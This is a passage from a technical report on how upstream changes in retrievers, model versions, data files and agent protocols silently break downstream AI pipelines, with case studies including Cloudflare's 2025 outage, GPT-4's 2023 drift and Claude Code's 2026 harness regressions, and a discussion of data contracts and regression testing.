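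*RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) tests what happens when a retriever is upgraded but the language model that reads its results stays the same. The system is a two-part pipeline, not a chain of agents. The retriever finds ten passages, and the language model uses them to answer a question. The paper replaced BM25, an older keyword-matching method, with three newer retrievers. On HotpotQA, a set of 7,405 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 6,484 questions, and one of the replacements, BGE, did so for 7,088. BGE succeeded on 747 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 143 where BM25 had succeeded.

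On the questions that each new retriever lost, between 15% and 21% of the answers went from right to wrong. Most of the others had already been wrong with the old passages. Across the three retrievers, 76 of the 79 answers that had been right became wrong. A team that looked only at the retriever's average would have seen a clear improvement. The new errors affected at most about 0.5% of the questions that BM25 had served, and the test used a single small reader, Qwen2.5-7B.

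An upstream change can affect more than accuracy. Wu and colleagues asked whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream one less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a partial answer for models that one company builds and another fine-tunes. The second company can undo a constraint that the first imposed, but the constraint still worsens the second company's trade-off between performance and its own requirements. Researchers have since asked how an upgrade affects the alignment of a team of agents.

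### Updates that keep old answers right

Wu and colleagues proposed restricting how a model's output can change between versions, for example by calibrating it, but they did not test this. If the fraud team in the earlier example had calibrated every version from the start, the model's scores would not have doubled. But calibration constrains only averages, so two calibrated models can still disagree about which payments are suspicious.

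Another approach is to train the new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, worked on image classifiers at Amazon. They call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips. They argued that companies seldom update such models because an update could break later processing steps. Flips occur even by chance, as two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values were both 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images.

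Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the new model's output differs from the old one's. In the main experiments, the penalty counted six times as much on images that the old model had classified correctly. When they trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a standard image collection, the method cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging 16 networks in both the old and the new version reduced flips to 1.70% and also lowered the error rate, but running 16 networks usually takes too much computation. When the new model had to distinguish twice as many classes as the old one, focal distillation only reduced flips from 8.05% to between 7% and 7.4%.

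Yan and colleagues designed their method to preserve only correct answers, so it is of limited help to a downstream model that has adapted to mistakes, such as the rural team's correction model.

Language models have the same problem. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that changing only the random seed caused negative flips in at least 1.55% of cases. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a company adapts a general model to its own task by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and has to retrain it after the general model changes. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, but 10.27% of the answers went from right to wrong.

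Echterhoff and colleagues' remedy is to train the new adapter further, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training pulls the adapter towards the new model when it predicts the right token and towards the old model when it predicts a wrong one. This also makes the new model more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes where it can't do better. They consider this useful because users have learned to work around those mistakes. On HellaSwag, flips fell by 40% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose to 79.53%.

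The results were weaker when the new model was much better than the old one. Flips on the same test rose from 3.09% to 3.33% for an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. For an update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 on school mathematics, flips fell by only a relative 2%, and accuracy dropped from 30.02% to 26.99%, because Phi 1 had solved only 3% of the problems and so had few correct answers to preserve. The method also requires access to both models' weights, which a company that rents a model from a vendor usually does not have.

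Such a company could keep the old component running beside the new one. Irankhah and Arif merged the rankings of BM25 and BGE and still passed on only ten passages. On HotpotQA, this reduced the lost questions from 143 to 24 and raised the net gain from 604 to 677. On another dataset, Natural Questions, it reduced the lost questions from 97 to 23 but lowered the net gain from 1,177 to 873.

With language models, the choice is usually between two answers, so it is necessary to know which questions to send to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no signal that was best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On code and harder mathematics, it often helped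 to measure how differently the two versions rated the same answer. They also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they discuss brought a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test with 164 programming problems, and they had chosen the signal after seeing the results.

### Replacing a model when agents exchange internal states

Some experimental systems let agents exchange internal states instead of text. These states are the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. Exchanging them saves the time spent writing and rereading messages, but it requires an interface, a small trained component that converts the sender's states into a form the receiver can use. A person cannot read such messages, and a schema could check little more than their size.

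*LatBridge* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of replacing the sending model while keeping the interface, using two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Agents that exchange text can fall back on a common language, but here the receiver got only a fixed instruction and the sender's states. It never saw the problem itself, so its score depended on what came through. On competition mathematics, a Qwen receiver solved 12% of the problems with the original sender, 0.67% after the replacement and 0.5% with no message. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent chooses each action, accuracy fell from 23.63% to zero after the replacement. Results with a Llama receiver were similar.

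LatBridge places a fixed language model, the Bridge, between sender and receiver. One interface connects the sender to the Bridge, and another connects the Bridge to the receiver. When engineers replace a model, they train only the interface next to it, or reuse one from an earlier replacement, and don't retrain any of the language models. The Bridge also reduces the number of interfaces. Connecting ten models directly to one another would take 90 interfaces, one for each ordered pair, while connecting them through a Bridge takes 20, two for each model.

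With matching interfaces, the small models averaged 14.8% on mathematics and 27.3% on ALFWorld across eight combinations of sender, Bridge and receiver. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 28.7% and 28.0%. These scores are low, but they show that information gets through again after a replacement.

A faster mode scored higher, averaging 50.5% and 44.8% for the larger models, but it is poor evidence that replacement works because it builds the receiver's input from the task prompt and uses nothing from the sender. With Qwen as both Bridge and receiver, for example, the mathematics score was 57.0% whichever model was the sender.

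The method also depends on the Bridge staying the same. Zhu and colleagues note that if it changes, the interfaces on both sides may need retraining, which could mean all 20 interfaces in a system with ten models. They tested mainly single handoffs, so it is not known how errors add up over several handoffs or after several replacements in a row.

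## Cloudflare's changed data file and the practice of data contracts

An upstream change can also do damage when no model has changed. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions brought down much of the traffic on the network of Cloudflare, whose servers sit between websites and their visitors to block attacks and speed up delivery. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), explained the failure the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. The system was a data pipeline ending in a machine-learning model, with no language-model agents, but the case is useful here because two programs received the same faulty file, and one crashed while the other kept running and produced wrong results.

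### The outage

Cloudflare's bot detector gives every request a score that indicates whether it came from a person or a program. Website owners use the scores in rules that block unwanted bots. The detector reads a file that lists the traits, called features, it should consider. Bot operators change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates a new version of the file with a database query every few minutes and sends it to all its machines at once.

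The query listed the name and type of every column in a table called `http_requests_features`, without specifying a database. Cloudflare uses ClickHouse, which spreads large tables over several servers. Users query such a table through a database named `default`, while the data is stored in a second database, `r0`. Until that day, users who listed columns saw only those in `default`. At 11:05 UTC, engineers deployed a change that also gave users explicit access to `r0`, to allow more precise control of permissions and limits. The query then returned the columns from both databases, so the file contained duplicate features.

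For the database team, this change was an improvement because it gave users an accurate list of the tables they could already access, but the query worked only with the earlier, incomplete list.

At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy, the program that handles each request, to a newer one. The newer proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so in use. The faulty file exceeded the limit, the code did not handle the resulting error, and the proxy crashed, so visitors saw an error page. (Prince describes the file as having doubled, but to pass 200 from about 60 it would have had to more than triple.)

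The older proxy reported no errors, but it failed to compute the bot scores properly and gave all traffic a score of zero. Zero meant that the detector had produced no usable score, but a blocking rule could not distinguish it from a genuine low score, which indicates a bot. A shop that blocked every request scoring below 30, for example, would have turned away all its customers. Prince reports large numbers of such false positives but gives no figure. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

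| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Two affected services fall back to the older proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
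| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The crash raised an alarm within minutes, but finding the cause took about two hours. Engineers were introducing the permissions gradually, and the query produced a faulty file only when it ran on a part of the database that already had them. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Internal errors rarely behave like this, and the team suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic, like several large ones in the recent past. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The team also spent some time trying to repair Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, because the first visible symptom appeared there.

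At 13:05, Cloudflare moved Workers KV and a login service back to the older proxy, where the same fault produced wrong bot scores without causing errors. This was a reasonable trade-off, because a login service needs a working proxy more than accurate bot scores.

Prince said Cloudflare would make four changes. It would check configuration files that it generates itself as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning off a feature everywhere, and review how each part of the proxy behaves after an error. It would also stop error reports from using up the machines' resources, because debugging software had slowed the network further during the outage.

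The outage complicates Thomson and Schinazi's advice that software should stop with a fatal error when its input breaks the specification. The newer proxy did stop, and people noticed, but millions of requests depended on it. A proxy that rejected the new file, kept using the last good one and alerted an engineer would have enforced the specification just as strictly without taking websites offline. Engineers began doing this by hand at 14:24.

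### What a data contract contains

A ban on duplicate features and a limit of 200 features would have been enough to reject the faulty file before it left the database. Rules like these are part of a data contract. The practice grew out of a common conflict in large companies, where analysts build reports on other teams' databases, and those teams change the databases without knowing who reads them. PayPal wrote a template for data contracts. According to Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)*, this template became the basis of an open standard that Bitol, a Linux Foundation project, has maintained since November 2023.

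The current version of the standard is 3.2.0, according to Bitol's *Open Standards for Product-Oriented Data Engineering & Management*. A contract is a single text file that people can review and compare like program code. Data Contract CLI's *Open Data Contract Standard*, part of the manual for a program that tests data against contracts, lists a contract's main parts, which include the fields and their types, the data's purpose, quality rules, service levels such as how fresh the data must be, the owner, and a version number.

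A short contract for the triage agent from the ticket example could look like this. A real contract would also say where the data is stored, so that the test program can find it.

```yaml
apiVersion: v3.2.0
kind: DataContract
id: urn:example:support:ticket-priorities
name: ticket_priorities
version: 1.0.0
status: active
description:
  purpose: Determines who handles each support ticket.
team:
  name: Support automation
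  members:
    - username: triage-owner@example.com
      role: Owner
schema:
  - name: tickets
    properties:
      - name: ticket
        logicalType: integer
        required: true
        unique: true
      - name: priority
        logicalType: integer
        required: true
        description: 1 is the most urgent level, 5 the least urgent.
        quality:
          - metric: invalidValues
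            arguments:
              validValues: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]
            mustBe: 0
          - type: text
            description: If no customer can pay, the ticket gets priority 1.
      - name: labelled_at
        logicalType: timestamp
        required: true
slaProperties:
  - property: freshness
    value: 30
    unit: minutes
    element: tickets.labelled_at
  - property: noticeOfChange
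    value: 14
    unit: days
```

| Clause | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|
| All three fields are present and have the right type | Yes |
| No ticket number appears twice | Yes |
| Priority is a whole number from 1 to 5 | Yes |
| The newest label is less than 30 minutes old | Yes |
| 1 is the most urgent level | No |
| A ticket about a total payment failure gets priority 1 | Not in this form, but a team can turn it into a query or a test case |
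| The owner is the person named | Only that the entry exists |
| Consumers get 14 days' notice of a change | No |

The reversed scale passes every check marked "yes". The clause about payment failures could catch it, but here it is a plain-language rule. Data Contract CLI's *Text Quality Rules* explains that the program does not run such rules and keeps them only as documentation until somebody replaces them with something executable. If the data included the text of each ticket, a query could test the meaning of the priority number by counting the tickets that contain "cannot take payments" and have a priority of 3 or more. The count should be zero, but it would rise after the reversal. The query is crude, since it would also count a ticket that says "you cannot take payments from my old card".

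Bitol's *Data Quality* provides ready-made measures for the simpler checks, including counts of rows, duplicates and missing values. The two rules for Cloudflare's file would take a few lines to write.

Notice of change is harder to express. Bitol's *Service-Level Agreement (SLA)* lists dates for the end of support and the end of life. It also lists a time within which to notify people, but this comes between the times to detect and to repair an issue, so it appears to concern faults that have already happened. The standard allows teams to add their own entries, such as `noticeOfChange` above, but no program will be able to act on them.

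A test program may also skip a clause without warning. According to Data Contract CLI's *Define your Service Levels*, the program tests only freshness and retention, the limit on how long data may be kept. It skips all other service levels, and the run still succeeds. Before version 3.2, Bitol's documentation recommended the name `latency` over `freshness`. A team that followed this advice would have a clause about late data that the program never tests, and would find out only by running the program in debugging mode.

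Version 3.2 also added a block of guidance for AI agents, with instructions, approved answers to common questions, and things an agent must not do with the data. *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1* (2026), a post by a contributor to the standard, argues that earlier readers of contracts already knew what the data meant, but a language model does not. Such guidance would help the router that had to guess whether "urgency: 1" was high or low, but it would not help with the reversed scale, because there the router reads the number correctly and the triage agent has departed from the contract.

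### Version numbers

People who rely on a data contract need a way to tell when it has changed. Most software projects use semantic versioning, which gives each version three numbers, such as 1.4.2. Under the usual rules, set out in the MCP TypeScript SDK's *Versioning Policy*, developers raise the first number for a change that breaks existing users' programs, the second for a compatible new feature, and the third for a compatible fix.

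Suppose the triage contract is at version 1.0.0. If the team adds an optional field with the reason for each label, the version becomes 1.1.0. If the team then corrects a labelling time that is an hour off, it publishes 1.1.1. Renaming the `priority` field would make the version 2.0.0. A router that accepts any version beginning with 1 keeps working through the first two changes and rejects the third until its owner updates the router.

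Reversing the scale also requires version 2.0.0, but only if the team counts a change of meaning as breaking. ETLantic, a small data pipeline project, explicitly counts it. The TypeScript kit's policy is narrower and covers changes in behaviour that break "documented contracts". Under that policy, a developer could reverse the scale and call it a minor change if nobody had written down that 1 is the most urgent.

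Even correcting the time can do harm, like repairing Google's miscalibrated signal. A consumer that was subtracting an hour will now be an hour off in the other direction, although the third number is meant for harmless fixes. The producer can't choose the right number without knowing what its consumers have built around the error.

Programs can help choose the number. Data Contract CLI's *Compare contract versions* describes a command that compares two versions of a contract and grades each difference as an error, a warning or information. Only an error makes the command report failure. A build system that checks only for failure will therefore let a warning through, even though the manual defines a warning as a change that may break something and needs review. The command also compares only the two contract files, so it misses an edit to the agent's prompt if the contract stays the same.

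### Tests that the consumer writes

Consumer-driven contract tests close part of this gap, because the team that depends on an output writes the test and the team that produces it has to pass. Pact is a widely used open-source tool for this. With the ticket queue, it would work as follows:

1. The router's developers write down an example. For a ticket reporting that no customer can pay, they expect a reply in which `priority` is 1.
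2. They run the router against a stand-in that gives exactly this reply, and check that the router sends the ticket to a person. Pact records the request and the expected reply in a file.
3. They pass the file to the triage agent's team, usually through a shared server called a broker.
4. Whenever the triage team changes something, its build system sends the recorded requests to the real triage agent and compares the replies with the file. Additional fields are allowed, but a missing field or a wrong value makes the build fail.
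5. Before a release, the triage team asks the broker whether the new version has passed the tests of every consumer version now in use.

The reversed scale fails at the fourth step, even if someone has updated the triage agent's own tests, because the router's example is in a file that belongs to another team. This works only if the example contains the actual value. Pact also lets developers require only a certain type, so that tests don't fail over values that are supposed to vary. A test that accepted any whole number would still pass after the reversal.

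Pact relies on the same request producing the same reply, apart from details such as dates, but a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose the router's team records 50 tickets and the triage agent labels each one correctly 98% of the time. If the runs are independent, the probability that all 50 pass is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The build would fail nearly two times out of three with nothing wrong, and developers would soon get used to rerunning it until it passed.

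An alternative is to run each ticket ten times and require 95% of the 500 labels to be correct. This test almost never fails with an unchanged agent. But if the agent starts to get the payments ticket wrong every time, the test still passes in about 96% of builds, because the expected share of correct labels falls only to about 96%.

Setting the requirement for each ticket separately works better. If at least eight of a ticket's ten labels must be right, the ticket that the agent always mislabels fails every time, and an unchanged agent causes a false alarm in about 4% of builds. Each change still requires 500 calls to the model. Free text, such as a summary for the next agent, is harder still to test because there is no single right wording to compare it with. A second model can check whether the required facts are present, but an update can change that model too.

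### What agent protocols specify

Tools for building agents have adopted the part of these contracts that software can check. Model providers offer structured outputs, which restrict the model at each step to tokens that keep its output valid under a schema. This prevents a missing field or a disallowed priority such as 7, but the model can still choose the wrong priority from the allowed values.

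The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how agents call tools. The server is the program that offers the tools, and the client is the program that calls them for the agent. MCP's June 2025 revision added structured tool output (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the date of the next one.

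Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes output schemas optional. If a tool has one, the server must return results that fit it, and the client should check them. Because the check is only recommended, a client that skips it still complies with the specification. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reported that Apple's programming environment broke the server's requirement by declaring an output schema for a tool and then returning no structured content.

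In the specification's own example, a weather tool returns a `temperature` that must be a number, and a description says the number is in Celsius. The schema doesn't check the unit, so if the provider switched to Fahrenheit, a reading of 22.5 would become 72.5 and still be valid. An upper limit of 60 would reject that value, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now lets schemas use every keyword of the current JSON Schema language to set such conditions. But a reading of 10 degrees Celsius would become 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is below the limit and would still be accepted.

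A tool's definition in the Model Context Protocol also has no field for its version. Developers can put the version in the tool's name, as in `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, one of the specification's sample names, and keep the old tool available beside the new one. A server can also notify clients when its list of tools changes, but this notice does not apply when only the data or code behind a tool changes. The protocol's public registry does require a unique version string each time a server is published, but it accepts any format, so the string need not indicate whether a change is breaking.

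The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent hands a whole task to another. Google introduced it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. In November, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* still listed 1.0.0 as the supported version. Each agent publishes a card, a file that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees the card and the task's progress but not the agent's model, memory, tools or plan.

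This helps companies keep their methods private, but it also hides the usual causes of silent failures. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent, and the card may stay the same. The card includes a version for the agent, which Google Cloud's *AgentCard* makes mandatory, but someone at the vendor has to decide that a change deserves a new one. For each skill, the card gives a description, examples and the kinds of output, such as text. The field list in the Lossless Group's notes on the protocol contains no schema for a skill's output, so A2A specifies less about the content of a result than MCP does. When the agent finishes, it sets the task's state to "completed" whether the result is right or wrong.

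Both protocols are much stricter about changes to themselves than about changes to a tool's or an agent's output, which still has no version check. MCP now keeps a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A changed its format in version 1.0, so that the state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". Old client code that looked for the word "completed" could have waited forever. But A2A clients state the protocol version with every request, and an agent that supports only 1.0 answers an older client with an error that identifies the problem.

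### Evidence and objections

There is little evidence that data contracts reduce incidents. Bitol promises on its site that teams will see breaking changes before they ship, but gives no count of incidents before and after a company adopted contracts. *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1* cites a finding by Tiger Data, a database company, that descriptions of meaning made a model's database queries 27% more accurate. It also cites a practitioner named Mishra, who reported gains of 8% from column types and 12% from semantic descriptions. These results concern how well a model interprets data that stays the same, not what happens when a producer changes it.

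The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the checkable clauses address common faults. Missing data or fields were among the most frequent problems in Singh and colleagues' audit of scientific tools, and a schema with required fields catches some of them. The duplicates in Cloudflare's data file were equally easy to detect. Neither case shows how often a company would have written the right rule in advance.

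Contracts also take work, most of which falls to the producer, while the consumers get most of the benefit. With agents, testing can also be expensive. If the triage team edits its prompt five times a day and runs 500 test calls per edit, it pays for 2,500 calls a day to protect an agent that labels 1,000 tickets. In practice, a team would run the full test only before a release or for edits that affect the meaning of the output. A contract that nobody maintains may be worse than none, because readers will rely on clauses that are no longer true.

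The hardest objection to answer is that data contracts don't cover the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues described. The finance script that pays refunds for priority 1 has no contract with the triage agent and no test in Pact. A published contract would let the script's author look up the scale, but the triage team still would not know whom to warn. Programmers know a more general form of this problem as Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Once a service has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its contract promises.

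Cloudflare's query depended on this sort of behaviour, because it relied on the list of columns leaving out `r0`, which was a side effect of how the permissions worked. A contract for the list would probably not have covered that omission, though a contract for the feature file would have stopped the duplicates at the next step. The engineers could have looked for such dependencies by rerunning queries that had recently read the list, under both the old and the new permissions, and comparing the results.

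## Behaviour that changed under the same product name: GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Code in 2026

Cloudflare's engineers could find the harmful change in their own records, but a company that rents a language model may have no such record, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time, on the same questions. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment shows how a small format change can affect a program that receives the output.

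### Code that stopped running

One task was to write Python code for 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a website whose automatic judge runs and tests each solution. The prompt asked for the code only. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The June version had started putting three backticks and the word "python" before its code, and three more backticks after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but Python cannot run them. Chen and colleagues then removed everything that was not code and had the judge test the answers again.

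| Version | Accepted as delivered | Accepted without the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

A pipeline that ran GPT-4's answers unedited would have gone from 26 working solutions to 5, while one that already removed markup would have gone from 26 to 35. With only 50 exercises, the rise could be partly due to chance, but the fall is too large to be explained that way.

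An even smaller change had a similar effect on another test, which asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the answer. A person would hardly notice, but a program that looks for exactly `[yes]` would miss `[Yes]`.

The same update improved an agent that came with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. The agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions, and with GPT-4 its share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model found the right answer but did not put it in the format LangChain's parser required, so the agent returned an error message.

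### Changed behaviour and lost capability

Many people took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities mostly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Providers then shape behaviour through regular fine-tuning, which is much cheaper.

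The first version included no check of whether the code inside the markup was correct. The later figure of 70% supports the objection, since GPT-4 had not become worse at these exercises.

The dispute over prime numbers is less clear-cut. Chen and colleagues first tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 non-primes and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "not prime", so neither was actually checking whether a number was prime. In a revised test with 500 primes and 500 non-primes, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The choice of non-primes probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew its non-primes at random, and most of those are divisible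 by 2 or 5.

A downstream parser receives only the text, so correct code inside backticks fails, just as the code would have failed if GPT-4 had lost the ability to program. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the effect on users can be very similar and that deployed software might simply break. But the repairs differ, because removing the markup takes a few lines of code, while a lost capability requires another model. The failure rate alone does not show which has happened, so an engineer has to read some of the outputs.

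Python does raise an error when it reaches the backticks. However, a pipeline designed to handle failures in generated code may catch the error and prompt the model again. The pipeline would then run slower, cost more and solve fewer problems, without any component reporting a fault. Developers could postpone the update by choosing a dated snapshot of the model, but OpenAI withdrew each snapshot after only a few months.

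### Requirements missing from the prompt

The coding prompt specified a format, and GPT-4 stopped following it. Yang and colleagues found that models meet requirements even less reliably when the prompt doesn't state them. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Some came from published prompts, and GPT-4o suggested others after considering what might go wrong or examining smaller models' mistakes. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it important.

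Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, in rotation, so every requirement appeared in half the prompts. A script or a language model then judged whether the outputs met each requirement, stated or not. People checked a sample of the language models' judgements and agreed with 95.6% of them.

The updates were between three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and between three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Outputs met a requirement less often after an update in 22.9% of cases, and about as often or more often in the rest. Unstated requirements regressed by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, for example, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

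Some of the 22.9% is probably due to chance, because each task had only 100 test examples and the figure counts even small falls. Chance is much less likely to explain falls of more than 20%.

The models were especially good at meeting unstated format requirements. In 70.7% of cases, they met the requirement at least 98% of the time. Developers therefore have little reason to write the format down, even though the next agent may come to depend on it, as Hyrum's law predicts.

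### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes also affected Cowork, an agent for other kinds of office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build their own agents. They did not affect the API, through which developers call the models directly.

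| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results in internal tests |
| Earlier reasoning discarded at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop in one evaluation |

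Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort level to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026), effort also controls how many files the agent reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before reporting back. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. An unattended agent that somebody else has built with the SDK has no user to read the dialog box.

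The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits remain available to the model at each later step. Anthropic caches recently processed text to make the next request cheaper, but after an hour without activity the cached text is gone and the model has to process the whole conversation again. To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Because of a bug, the harness deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current task disappeared.

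Claude kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also repeatedly invalidated the cache, which probably explains separate complaints about reaching usage limits too soon.

Anthropic made the third change to prepare Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. It added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In a chain, limiting the final response could do further damage, because that response is often all the next agent receives.

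### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not tell them apart from the usual variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Many employees were also using internal builds of Claude Code instead of the public build.

The bug that deleted reasoning was particularly hard to reproduce. It occurred only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments interfered with testing. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even in builds meant for the public. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews as well as unit and end-to-end tests, and engineers needed more than a week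 to find the cause. Opus 4.7 found the bug when they later had it review the code along with the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from reading first towards editing first, with less visible reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that a setting introduced in February hid the reasoning from the display without reducing it. That weakens the evidence about reasoning, but a display setting does not explain why the agent used its tools differently.

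A company that had built an agent with the SDK would have struggled to locate the fault. Its own code and prompts had not changed, and a test of the model through the API would have shown no change either, because the fault was not in the models, as Willison (2026) noted. Only a test of the complete agent could have revealed the problem. InfoQ quotes a user who said of drops in quality that "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream", but the user was discussing a different issue, Claude Code passing some tasks to a cheaper model, and gave no measurements.

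Earlier faults came from other parts of the system. Willison (2025) reported that a faulty update to the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of Opus 4.1's responses worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, with malformed output and problems with tool calls. In January 2026, Thariq of the Claude Code team confirmed another harness fault, which Anthropic introduced on the 26th and rolled back on the 28th.

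After the April investigation, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes meant for one model would apply only to that model. Anthropic would also give any change that might make Claude less capable a longer trial period and release it gradually. It promised to explain product decisions on X and GitHub. This helps developers who read the posts, but an agent built with the SDK still has no automatic way to detect a change in behaviour.

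### Regression tests for outputs that vary

A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so a team that tests for regressions has to decide how much difference counts as a regression.

Testing a model update still begins with a fixed set of test cases. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied ten possible updates among five models of the GPT-3.5 family, using four prompts that asked whether an online comment was toxic. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. If every such answer failed the build, hardly any update would pass. But an overall average can hide regressions concentrated in one kind of case. On one of their two datasets, discussions from GitHub, 90% of the regressions concerned toxic discussions, which made up fewer than half of the cases.

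They recommend testing groups of similar cases and raising an alarm when a group's score falls by more than a set amount. Someone has to choose the groups, though *CASPER* (2026) proposes a way to automate this. The team should also record which prompt it used with which model. Between GPT-3.5's March and June versions, accuracy on the other dataset fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 91.5% to 92.8% with a detailed one.

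To tell how much of a difference between two model versions is ordinary variation, testers need to run each version more than once. Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice each. Between runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the versions, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than chance would explain.

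Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to remove the variation unless the agent will run at the lower temperature in practice, because the setting changes the behaviour under test. Lowering it may not remove the variation anyway, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that outputs can vary even at the least random setting, depending on how the server groups requests.

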